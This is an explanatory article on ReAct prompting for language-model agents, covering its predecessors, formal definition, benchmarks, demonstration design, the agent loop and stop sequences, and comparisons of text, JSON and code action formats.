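# ReAct prompting: alternating reasoning and actions in language-model agents, and the role of few-shot examples

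## What ReAct is and what it was built from

ReAct is a way of prompting a large language model so that it writes short pieces of reasoning between the actions it takes. Suppose someone wants a model to answer questions using Wikipedia. They put a few worked examples at the top of the prompt. Each example shows a remark about what to find out, a search command and the text that the search returned, and repeats this sequence until it reaches the answer. The model continues a new question in the same pattern, while an ordinary program runs the searches. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the method in *ReAct* (2022). The name combines "reasoning" and "acting".

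An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, sees their results and continues until the task ends. A thought is a piece of reasoning that the agent writes for itself. An action is a command that the surrounding program executes, an observation is the text that comes back, and a trajectory is the full record for one task. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls ReAct's cycle a "canonical control loop" for agents whose ability to use tools comes from a prompt. It also describes how developers have since trained much of that ability into the model instead.

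### Language models and few-shot prompting

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is to follow (strictly, each token, which may be a word or a fragment of one). Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, set out the usual formula, in which the probability of a text W made of the words w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on is a product:

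p(W) = p(w_0) · p(w_1 | w_0) · p(w_2 | w_0, w_1) · …

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To generate text, a program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. The starting text is called the prompt. To get something from the model, a user has to write a prompt whose likely continuation is what they want.

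Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, turned this into a general method with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They put several solved instances of a task, called demonstrations, into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and let the model continue. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences with their French versions, then an English sentence alone. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The usual alternative was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and typically required thousands of labelled examples or more for each new task. Few-shot prompting changes no weights, and its effect lasts only as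 long as the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

A demonstration clearly supplies format. Brown and colleagues describe a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. The request does not specify what the table should contain or how it should look, but a single example would. It is harder to tell whether demonstrations also teach a model new abilities. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes a pattern from training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the process as pattern completion. It adds that later fine-tuning on human feedback particularly strengthened zero-shot performance, so an instruction may now achieve some of what once required examples.

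### Turning text into actions

A language model produces only text, so a program around it, called the scaffold, carries out actions such as opening a web page or moving a robot's arm. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, looks in the output for a command in an agreed syntax, executes the command and appends the result as an observation. Then it runs the model again on the longer text.

For their experiments with Wikipedia, Yao and colleagues defined three commands. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the article on that entity, or a list of five similar titles if there is no such article. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the task. Search systems of the time could retrieve passages far better, but Yao and colleagues deliberately chose weak tools to imitate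 a person using Wikipedia and to make the model work out in words what to look for next.

The syntax, or action format, has to be exact because a program written to parse `search[...]` cannot act on a sentence that suggests a search. Many current models are trained to output tool calls as structured data, an ability known as function calling. A model without this ability has to learn the format from extra training or from its prompt.

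### The two lines of work that ReAct joined

By 2022, researchers had prompts that made language models reason and systems that made them act, but they had mostly studied the two separately.

ReAct took its reasoning side from chain-of-thought prompting. Each demonstration in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has an input, a chain of thought and an output, where the chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. In one demonstration, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A standard demonstration would give only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first states that two cans of three make six balls, and that five plus six is eleven. After a few such examples, the model writes out steps for a new problem before it answers. A longer problem gets more steps and therefore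 more computation, and the model predicts each step from text that includes the steps before it.

Chain-of-thought reasoning suits a word problem, which contains everything needed to solve it. But when a question is about the world, the facts in the chain have to come from what the model learned in training. Yao and colleagues call such reasoning "a static black box". If the model gets a date wrong in its first step, no outside source corrects it, and the later steps build on the mistake.

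Acting systems had the opposite gap. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page, and had to reply with one command from a short list, such as search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up a step and did nothing else, so the model had no place to reason in writing. Each step also began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was whatever the summary recorded. Training on ordinary text does not teach a model which commands are valid, so Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers to improve answer quality.

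SayCan, the system that Ahn and colleagues built for a kitchen robot, restricted the language model further. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For every skill π with description ℓ_π, the system multiplies two probabilities:

p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

The right-hand factor comes from the language model and measures how well the description fits as the next step towards the user's instruction i. The left-hand factor comes from a separately trained component and estimates the chance of c_π, the successful completion of the skill, from the current state s. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, the program adds its description to the prompt, and the process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done". This keeps the model from proposing to use a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. But the program does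 not record in the prompt whether the last skill worked, so the situation affects the choice only through the feasibility estimate. Ahn and colleagues also tried a variant with some reasoning, in which the model explains the request before writing the plan (the user wants a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, so a lime soda will do). The model writes this explanation only once, before the robot acts.

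Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) closed that loop in *Inner Monologue*. As the robot worked, their system kept adding to the prompt whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view and, if the model had asked a question about the scene, a person's answer. The language model needed only few-shot prompting, with no additional training. Yao and colleagues credit this as the first closed-loop system of its kind that they know of, and say that ReAct builds on it. But they object to the name because they think the "monologue" consists of reports on the environment and on what remains to be done, with no real thinking. The distinction is less sharp than that, since in one tabletop version Huang and colleagues added chain-of-thought to help the model keep track of which goals it had reached. ReAct's contribution is better described as generality, because its thoughts can be about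 anything and appear at any point in the trajectory, in tasks as different as fact-checking and shopping.

### The formal definition

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At time step t the agent receives an observation o_t from O, the set of possible observations. It then takes an action a_t from A, the set of actions available in the environment. The context c_t is everything that has happened so far, in order:

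c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The agent chooses actions using its policy, written π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action a_t given the context c_t. (This π is unrelated to the π that denotes skills in SayCan.) In a language-model agent, the context is the text so far, and the policy is the model's prediction of how that text continues.

ReAct changes the set of things the agent can choose from. In place of A it has

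Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all, and ∪ means that the agent may pick from either set. If it picks from A, things go as before, and the context grows by an action and a new observation. If it picks some text â_t from L, that text is a thought. A thought has no effect on the environment, so no observation comes back, and the new context is just the old one with the thought added:

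c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)

A thought brings in no new information from outside, but it can help the model choose its next action. According to Yao and colleagues, the step from a long context to the right action can be "highly implicit" and require a lot of computation. When the model writes down an intermediate result as a thought, it has less to work out in its next prediction. Chain-of-thought prompting has the same rationale, but in ReAct the reasoning resumes each time new observations arrive.

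A demonstration from Yao and colleagues' prompt illustrates the definition. The question asks how high the land is in the area reached by the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The first thought is a plan, and the first action searches for the orogeny. The observation does not mention an eastern sector. The second thought states this, and the next action looks up "eastern sector" on the page, which yields the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name has two meanings, so the next thought is to search for the region in the United States. That search gives an elevation of 1,800 to 7,000 feet, the last thought states the answer, and `finish` ends the task. These steps add five thoughts, five actions and four observations to the context.

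Because L is unlimited, an agent would find it very hard to discover by trial and error which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that was already good at predicting sensible text, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Without changing its weights, they prompted it with one to six demonstrations, each a trajectory in which a person had written thoughts alongside the actions. In the question-answering demonstrations, a thought precedes every action. Household and shopping tasks can take many more actions, so thoughts there are sparse and appear wherever the model generates them.

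### The test environments

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions based on Wikipedia, most of which require facts from more than one article. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to identify him as Thom Yorke, the "bridge entity", and then find his birth date. The dataset includes the relevant paragraphs, but Yao and colleagues gave their agent only the question.

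*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar dataset for fact-checking. It contains 185,445 claims, each labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA means combining one article that places the riots in Los Angeles County with another that gives the county's population rank.

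ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text game set in simulated homes. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands such as "go to" or "open". A failed command produces only the message "Nothing happens". Experiments commonly use 134 test games set in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

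WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 12,087 written shopping requests for it. The agent searches, clicks through pages, selects options such as size and colour, and buys one item. Its score depends on the share of requirements (attributes, options and price limit) that the item meets, with a deduction for the wrong type of product. The success rate is the share of test tasks an agent completes, and a WebShop task counts as complete only if the purchase earns the full score.

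AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing Python code. It offers 457 APIs, commands that let one program control another. According to *ProST* (2025), its 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code, and 417 of them form a harder test set with applications absent from the training tasks.

### Reasoning or demonstrations

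A ReAct demonstration fixes the action format, shows a workable order of steps, gives a sample of what the environment sends back, and includes thoughts. When an agent with such a prompt completes a task, it is unclear how much of its success comes from the reasoning it wrote along the way and how much from the examples it was following.

Yao and colleagues ran a partial test by deleting parts of their own demonstrations. Removing the thoughts from a ReAct prompt leaves an Act-only prompt with the same tasks and the same actions in the same order. If ReAct scores higher than Act-only, the thoughts must be responsible.

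The thoughts could be responsible in two ways, because they occur both in the demonstrations, where a person wrote them, and in the new trajectory, where the model writes them. Removing them from the demonstrations also removes them from the new trajectory. In a demonstration of a household task, a thought about where a desk lamp is likely to be is both an example of reasoning and a hint about where to look. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to vary the content of the thoughts, or the tasks the demonstrations come from, and keep everything else the same. The answer determines whether someone building an agent should work on getting the model to reason more or on finding better examples. This choice is more pressing with newer models, since many are already trained to reason again between tool calls, which is called interleaved thinking, and need no demonstration to start.

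## Writing the prompt and running the loop

A ReAct agent needs a prompt and a short program. To write the prompt, a developer chooses a small set of actions and solves a few practice tasks by hand with only those actions, writing down thoughts along the way. These trajectories become the demonstrations, and the new task follows them in the prompt. The program runs the usual loop, in which the model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the observation. The program also has to stop the model from generating text before each observation and end the run at a step limit.

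### Solving tasks by hand

The prompt writer has to define the actions before writing the demonstrations, because a demonstration is only useful if the agent can do what it shows. Someone who solved a HotpotQA question with an ordinary search engine would record steps that the agent cannot reproduce with `search`, `lookup` and `finish`.

The observations should be real too, including the unhelpful ones. In one of Yao and colleagues' demonstrations, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no article with that exact title and returns a list of similar ones. The next thought is to try the film of that name, and the next action searches for it. Without this failed search, the HotpotQA prompt would contain no example of what to do when an article is missing.

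Yao and colleagues spent little effort on choosing tasks or polishing the thoughts. They randomly chose six questions from HotpotQA's training set and three claims from FEVER's, and found that adding more examples did not improve performance. For ALFWorld, they annotated three games of each task type and put two of them in each prompt. The WebShop prompt has a single demonstration. They say the annotators just typed their thoughts on top of the actions they took.

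Writing the prompt takes little effort, but the result needs proofreading. A thought in the WebShop demonstration describes two products as bright citrus deodorants, although the listing for the second gives its scent as ginger. That slip is harmless because the agent then opens the first product. An error in the Act-only prompt for ALFWorld's cleaning tasks could matter more, since the version printed in the paper still contains one thought. If the prompt used in the experiments had the same flaw, the comparison between ReAct and Act-only prompting was slightly less clean than it appears.

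### The loop

For question answering, the program fits in a few lines:

```
text = demonstrations + new question
for i = 1 to step_limit:
    text = text + "Thought i:"
    output = model(text, stop at "Observation i:")
    text = text + output
    action = the command after "Action i:" in output
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    result = environment(action)
    text = text + "Observation i:" + result
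return no answer
```

Here `model` continues a text and `environment` carries out a command, such as a Wikipedia search. The program writes the label "Thought i:", so the model cannot skip straight to an action. The program adds each round to the text and removes nothing, so in the fifth round the model's input contains the demonstrations, the question and the previous four rounds.

Stopping the model before it writes an observation is essential. In the demonstrations, an observation follows almost every action, so a model left to run would continue the pattern by inventing a plausible passage from Wikipedia. It would then treat that passage as a search result in its next thought, and it could reach a final answer without one real search, in text that looks just like a proper trajectory.

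The usual safeguard is a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. In the third round, Yao and colleagues' program ends the prompt with "Thought 3:" and sets a new line beginning "Observation 3:" as the stop sequence. The model writes a thought and an action, and generation stops before it can add a result. The stop sequence has to match the label in the demonstrations. If they use "Result:" but the stop sequence is "Observation:", generation continues past the action. In ALFWorld, where a command takes up one line, the program can stop generation at the end of the line.

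The step limit stops an agent that might otherwise never finish. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for a HotpotQA question and five for a FEVER claim, and found that more steps did not help. In one common failure, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same thoughts and actions. They suspect greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and suggest that a better decoding method might help. An agent that writes no thoughts can also loop. In one ALFWorld game, the Act-only agent picks up a knife and tries to clean it before going to the sink. The game returns "Nothing happens", and the agent keeps going back to the same three countertops and trying the same commands.

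An agent that reaches its step limit has no answer, so the developer has to decide what happens next. In one version, Yao and colleagues fell back on chain-of-thought prompting. They sampled 21 chains of reasoning, with no searches, and took the most common answer. They also tried the reverse order, sampling first and running the ReAct agent only if no answer appeared in at least half of the samples. They took this disagreement as a sign that the model did not know the answer.

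### One demonstration, line by line

The first demonstration in the HotpotQA prompt is the Colorado orogeny question from the previous section, which asks for the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. The table shortens the thoughts and observations but quotes the actions exactly.

| Step | Thought | What the thought does | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
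| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector extends into, then find that area's elevation | Decomposes the question | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | A sentence calling it an episode of mountain building |
| 2 | There is no mention of the eastern sector, so look it up | Notes a gap and changes the tool | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains and has a name of its own, the Central Plains orogeny |
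| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so find their elevation | Extracts a fact and returns to the plan | `Search[High Plains]` | A notice that the name can mean two regions |
| 4 | Search for the High Plains in the United States instead | Reformulates the search | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, with the same figures in metres |
| 5 | That range is the answer | Concludes | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | None |

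The first thought is a plan that refers only to "the area", because the writer does not yet know which area the eastern sector reaches. The writer names it in the third thought.

In the second thought, the writer notes that the observation is missing something, which is hard to convey through actions alone. In the Act-only version of the demonstration, the `Lookup` command follows the search result without explanation, and the model has to infer that the writer used it because the first passage didn't help.

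In the third step, the observation contains two names that the agent could search for next, the High Plains and the Central Plains orogeny. Only the High Plains matter, since the question is about the land, not the orogeny. The thought repeats that name, omits the orogeny and adds what remains to be found.

The fourth thought is one short sentence that doesn't explain why the agent chose the American region, so readers have to infer the reason from knowing where Colorado is. Thoughts in a demonstration can therefore leave out much of the reasoning behind an action. The last thought repeats the evidence before giving the answer, which is only a range in feet. Keeping the answer this short is useful for HotpotQA, where the scoring compares it with a reference text and may reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

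The other demonstrations contain further kinds of reasoning. In one thought, the agent compares 1844 with 1989 to find out which of two magazines is older. In another demonstration, it has to say whether *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture* is a documentary about Finnish rock groups. It first plans to search for both, but finds that the first film is about an American politician, so it picks the other by elimination without looking it up.

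A demonstration can also show the model when to give up. In one FEVER demonstration, the claim is that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the American singles chart in 2003. The agent finds the chart position but no year, and finishes with "not enough information". Yao and colleagues also print a trajectory in which the model checks whether Soyuz, the Russian spacecraft, was part of the American space programme. It searches for both and finds no mention of one in the article on the other. It then repeats a sentence from the demonstration, "I am not sure if this claim is true or not", and gives the same verdict, though the correct one was "refuted". The identical wording makes it likely that the model was following the example, but one trajectory cannot prove that the demonstration caused the mistake.

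### Dense and sparse thoughts

Writing a thought before every action, as in the Colorado demonstration, suits a question that takes a handful of searches. Yao and colleagues call such thoughts dense. An ALFWorld game is longer. It can have more than 50 places to look, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps. Most of these steps need no explanation. An agent that has decided to check the cabinets one by one gains little from restating this at each cabinet, and the repetition would clutter the text it has to work from.

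For ALFWorld and WebShop, therefore, Yao and colleagues wrote demonstrations with sparse thoughts and let the model determine where to put its own. The program no longer writes the label "Thought". Instead, the model can begin any line with `think:`, as though thinking were one more command in the game. This excerpt comes from a demonstration in which the agent has to put a clean lettuce on the dining table:

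```
> think: First I need to find a lettuce. [...] starting with fridge 1.
OK.
> go to fridge 1
The fridge 1 is closed.
```

The omitted part lists places where a lettuce is likely to be, such as the fridge, the dining table and the sink. The reply "OK." contains no information, but it keeps the text in a regular pattern of one reply to each line the agent writes. The program in *ReAct Prompting*, Yao and colleagues' code repository, sets the reply to "OK." whenever a line begins with `think:`. The game has no such command and would itself reply "Nothing happens". WebShop works the same way, with thoughts written as `think[...]`.

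The lettuce demonstration has five thoughts and eight actions. The first thought divides the task into finding, cleaning and placing the lettuce, and the second suggests where to look. Each of the other three comes just after the agent has completed a stage (found the lettuce, picked it up, cleaned it) and names the next stage. The model reproduced this pattern in a new game where it had to clean a knife. It wrote five thoughts and took 16 actions, visiting 11 places in a row without a thought in between.

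That run of visits also shows a risk of sparse thoughts. Six of the eleven places were closed cabinets or drawers, and the agent opened none of them, although the agent in the demonstration had opened a closed fridge. It succeeded because the knife was on a countertop. If the knife had been in a closed drawer, the agent would have walked past it without writing a thought that noted it had not looked inside.

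Yao and colleagues tested dense thoughts in ALFWorld with a variant modelled on *Inner Monologue*, an earlier robot system, in which the agent restated its current goal before almost every action. This variant scored lower than ordinary ReAct. In the knife game, its first thought was to find a clean knife and put it on the countertop, so it never planned to clean one. It put a dirty knife on the countertop, then kept repeating that it had to put the knife there. However, the variant's demonstrations also lacked thoughts about where objects are likely to be or when a stage is complete, so the lower score may come from these omissions rather than from the density of thoughts.

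More recent work suggests that dense thoughts can help in the same game if they have the right content. In *ReflAct* (2025), the agent compares its situation with its long-term goal before each action. This comparison replaces ReAct's usual thoughts, and the method adds no other components. *ReflAct* reports that the change substantially reduced hallucination in tests with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models in ALFWorld and two other text environments. Comparing the current situation with the goal might help an agent notice that it is holding a dirty knife, whereas merely repeating the goal, as in the *Inner Monologue* variant, would not.

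A model that makes tool calls as structured data can call a tool without writing anything first, so a developer who wants dense thoughts needs another way to enforce them. A tutorial notebook on ReAct runs the model twice in each round, first without tools, so that it can only write a thought, and then with tools, so that it can act. This guarantees a thought but roughly doubles the number of model calls.

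### Prompts without demonstrations

Many developers now write no demonstrations at all. The README file of *ReAct Prompting* already refers anyone with a new task to the "zero-shot ReAct Agent" in LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. An instruction-only prompt describes the tools and the format. For the three Wikipedia actions, it could look like this:

```
Answer the question using these tools:
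search[entity]: returns the opening of the Wikipedia article
lookup[string]: returns the next sentence containing the string
finish[answer]: submits the answer and ends the task
In each step, write a line beginning "Thought:" and then
a line beginning "Action:". You will receive the result
on a line beginning "Observation:".
```

The loop barely changes. The program puts the question after the instructions, stops the model before each observation and adds the real result. Some prompts are even shorter. The whole instruction in the tutorial *ReAct Pattern* tells the model that it is a ReAct agent, names the parts of a step in order and asks for a final answer when it is done. A prompt this short relies on the model having seen the ReAct pattern in training. The instruction also tells the model to "wait for Observation", but a model can only end its output, and if it doesn't do so at the right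 place, the program has to cut it off. The tutorial limits the loop to ten steps.

A model given only demonstrations has to infer the rules. Nothing in the Colorado example states that `Lookup` searches the page the agent last opened, or that `Search` needs the title of an article. The model has to work this out from how the commands behave in a few examples, and it may also pick up incidental features of those examples, as the Soyuz trajectory suggests. Instructions alone make the rules explicit, but they don't show the model how finely to divide a question, how long a thought should be, what a failed search looks like or when to stop searching. The model also won't see that the answer should be a bare phrase unless the developer adds a rule for this.

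IBM notes in an explanation of ReAct agents that they benefit greatly from models that reason and follow instructions well. The ability to follow instructions is especially important when the prompt has no examples, because the model has no pattern to copy if it misreads the instructions. But a prompt without examples is much shorter, and a developer can add a tool by adding a line, whereas examples might need rewriting.

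Developers can also combine an instruction with demonstrations. Yao and colleagues' FEVER prompt opens with a sentence naming the three possible verdicts, followed by demonstrations. The instruction can cover rules that are easy to state, such as the list of tools, leaving the demonstrations to show what is hard to describe, such as how to recover from an ambiguous search result.

### Correcting an agent by editing a thought

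Because the agent's reasoning is ordinary text in the context, a person can edit it while the agent is working. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this in an ALFWorld game in which the agent had to find a keychain. The original run failed because of a false statement in a thought at step 17. A person deleted that sentence and later added hints to the thought at step 23. The agent then generated different thoughts and actions and completed the task, without the person typing any of the dozens of actions it required.

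Editing a false thought works because the model has no memory of the game apart from the text. Once the false sentence is gone, nothing in the context leads the model to act on it. Rewriting a thought is also safe because thoughts have no effect on the environment. If someone rewrote a past action, the text would no longer match the state of the game, and the agent might read that it had opened a drawer that was still closed. An edit should come soon after the faulty thought because it cannot undo actions the agent has already taken as a result.

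Yao and colleagues argue that it is difficult for a person to correct an agent that doesn't write out its thoughts. If the person replaces one action of an Act-only agent, the agent may carry on as before, because the mistaken assumption behind the action remains. Editing a written thought can correct that assumption and so change many later actions.

The evidence comes from a single game, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study to future work. The game does not show how often an edit changes the outcome, or how often a person watching would spot the faulty thought in time. Editing also requires someone to read along, which is practical for one game but not for thousands.

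Later methods have the model do the checking. In *Reflect before Act* (2025), the model reviews its next planned action and corrects it if needed before the program executes it. Agents using this method completed 98.51% of ALFWorld tasks and 61% of WebShop tasks, more than strong baselines in both. Because the review comes before the action, there is nothing to undo if the model finds a mistake. But the same model makes and checks the plan, so a false belief like the one the person removed in the keychain game could survive the review.

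## Choosing the action format

Developers mostly use one of three action formats: free text that a parser reads, function calling, or executable code. The choice affects how many actions fail, how many steps a task takes, and whether the model can reason before it acts.

### How demonstrations teach syntax

A model picks up an action format by continuing the pattern in its prompt. If every line labelled "Action" in six example trajectories has a command followed by an argument in square brackets, the model will most likely write its next action the same way. The examples also show the model what the actions are called, so that it writes `Lookup` and not `Find`, and how to order the arguments, as in ALFWorld's `put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1`, where the object comes before the place. The model also tends to match the length of the arguments, so if every example search is for a short title,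 it is unlikely to search for a whole question.

Suppose a parser expects a command name, an argument in square brackets and nothing else on the line. The model might write any of these:

```
Search[High Plains (United States)]
Search: High Plains (United States)
Search[High Plains (United States)] to find the elevation
```

A person would understand all three, but the parser accepts only the first. The second has a colon where the brackets should be, and the third has extra words at the end. Formatting errors like these can determine the result of an experiment. GPT-4o once scored zero on ALFWorld because the program could not parse its output.

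A poorly matched demonstration makes a model more likely to deviate slightly from the expected format. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a demonstration with two names, then asked it to join the last letters of four. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, re-scored their outputs with a strict pattern that accepted only four letters in a row after "answer is", and the model scored 35%. With patterns that also allowed spaces, hyphens, quotation marks or a colon, the same outputs scored 61%. When Kurt reran the model with four names in the demonstration, it scored 65% with the strict pattern and 66% with the flexible ones. The model now almost always wrote its answer in the expected form, though the demonstration may not explain the whole change because the rerun also used different software.

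As the trajectory grows, the agent's own actions become further examples of the action format. This usually helps, but the model may also copy a malformed action that stays in the context. A scaffold can reduce that risk by removing the malformed action or by returning an error message that shows the correct syntax.

### One task in three formats

Suppose an agent has to find out which of Bogotá, La Paz and Quito is highest, using a tool called `elevation` that returns a city's height in metres. In free text, its first step could look like this:

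```
Thought: I need the height of each city. I'll start with Bogotá.
Action: elevation[Bogotá]
Observation: 2640
```

The agent repeats this for the other two cities and then gives its answer. With function calling, the developer describes the tool in a schema, which lists its name, its arguments and their types, and the model emits a structured object:

```
{"tool": "elevation", "args": {"city": "Bogotá"}}
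```

Many models can emit several of these objects at once, so the three look-ups may fit in one step. With code, the whole task is one action:

```
cities = ["Bogotá", "La Paz", "Quito"]
heights = {city: elevation(city) for city in cities}
print(max(heights, key=heights.get))
```

The only observation is "La Paz".

Free text works with any model that can continue a pattern, and it suits environments such as ALFWorld that already take typed commands. However, the parser has to handle every variation the model produces, as well as awkward arguments such as a title containing a square bracket. Text can still be more accurate than structured calls. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had models choose tools in ordinary language and compared this with JSON, the notation in the function-calling example. Over 6,400 trials with ten models, in customer service and mental health,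 tool-calling accuracy was 18.4 percentage points higher with ordinary language. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gained most. But the method also separates choosing a tool from writing the reply to the user, so the change of format may account for only part of the gain.

Function calling spares the developer from writing a parser and handles arguments with many fields, but it depends on the model's training. In early experiments in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked models to make single tool calls as code, text or JSON. Llama 2 13B got 38.1% right as code and 37.3% as text, but only 8.5% as JSON. Closed models did reasonably well with JSON, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that developers had trained these models for it.

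The argument for code comes from the same paper. Wang and colleagues called their method CodeAct and gave several reasons for it. Models are trained on a great deal of code. Python has variables and loops, so a single action can pass one tool's result to another. The agent can also use existing software packages as tools and learn what went wrong from Python's error messages. On 82 tasks that usually required several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded in 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. One exception was Claude Instant, which scored 31.7% with JSON and 20.7% with code.

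That comparison favoured code in one respect, because the instructions for text and JSON allowed only one tool call per turn. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) still finds an advantage for code, which leads JSON by 18.8 points when a task needs a chain of 12 or more calls, but has no lead when the chain is short. With JSON, each call in the chain requires another run of the model, which adds another chance of error. Making many calls at once also has a limit. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making the calls altogether when a task required more than about 70 in parallel.

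Code can also save many tokens, since intermediate results stay in variables and out of the context. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), switching from JSON calls to code cut token use by 84% for a Qwen model, 70% for a Gemma model and 90% for a Nemotron model. Success rose by 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could have been due to chance.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared code with tool calling in robot agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra. The code agent solved 96 task instances that the tool-calling agent didn't, and the tool-calling agent solved 36 that the code agent didn't. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent ran out of model calls. The format doesn't explain the whole difference, because in about a quarter of the cases that only the code agent solved, it just called the robot's movement policy, which happened to succeed for it and not for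 the other agent. On the simplest tasks the two cost almost the same, at $0.96 per episode for code and $0.94 for tool calling.

The main drawback of code is that the program has to run whatever the model writes, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to everything else. Code also lets an agent take many actions without reasoning between them. If an agent puts twelve calls in one script, it can't write a thought after each result, so when the second call returns something odd, the other ten still run unless the script checks for it. For exploratory work, several short scripts are safer than one long one.

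If a model already knows the basic syntax of function calls or code, it doesn't need demonstrations to learn it. Weaker models may still need demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested models on 82 tasks without any, and no open-weight model solved more than 16% of them. They suggested that this was partly because the models had trouble following complex instructions without an example. Demonstrations also help with requirements that a schema cannot express. For example, a call to `search` with the argument "How high are the High Plains?" is valid JSON, but it fails if the tool expects an article title.

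### The tool-use tax

Offering tools in any format changes the prompt and the way the model works, and this may harm performance more than the tools improve it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this harm the "tool-use tax" in *Are Tools All We Need?* and measured its parts. They added distracting sentences to questions from HotpotQA and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. These sentences gave background on the topic, paraphrased the evidence, described similar events involving other people, or hedged the facts with words like "reportedly". The models tested were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. They had a calculator for GSM8K, and for HotpotQA they could also search and read sentences and compare values.

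The method is to start with plain chain-of-thought and add one piece of the tool-calling setup at a time. First the prompt asks for the style of function calling, but the model has no tools. Next the model can call tools, but each call returns a meaningless placeholder. Finally the tools work. If Acc is accuracy, the three differences add up to the total effect:

Acc(working tools) − Acc(chain-of-thought) = Δ_style + Δ_protocol + Δ_tool

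Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K was 85.44% with chain-of-thought, 84.84% with the new prompt style, 30.64% with placeholder tools and 52.08% with a working calculator. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Prompt style | Calling protocol | Running the tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
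| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

Tools lowered accuracy in every row, though only slightly on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "capability overlap". Of the GSM8K problems that a model solved with a working calculator but not with a placeholder, it could also solve 90% to 95% by chain-of-thought alone, so the calculator mostly made up for accuracy that the protocol had lost. On HotpotQA, the overlap ranged from 56% for GPT-4.1-mini to 88% for Qwen3-4B.

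The individual failures support the same conclusion. Of the GSM8K problems that the agents got wrong, chain-of-thought had solved between 70% and 79%. For the two Qwen models, the most common symptom was too little computation. Qwen3-32B called the calculator about once per problem and then answered, even though many problems take several steps. In another test, the calculator returned the correct final answer, but GPT-4.1-mini still got only 82.24% right, so it sometimes had the answer in its context and gave a different one. Removing the distracting sentences changed the agents' accuracy on GSM8K by at most four points.

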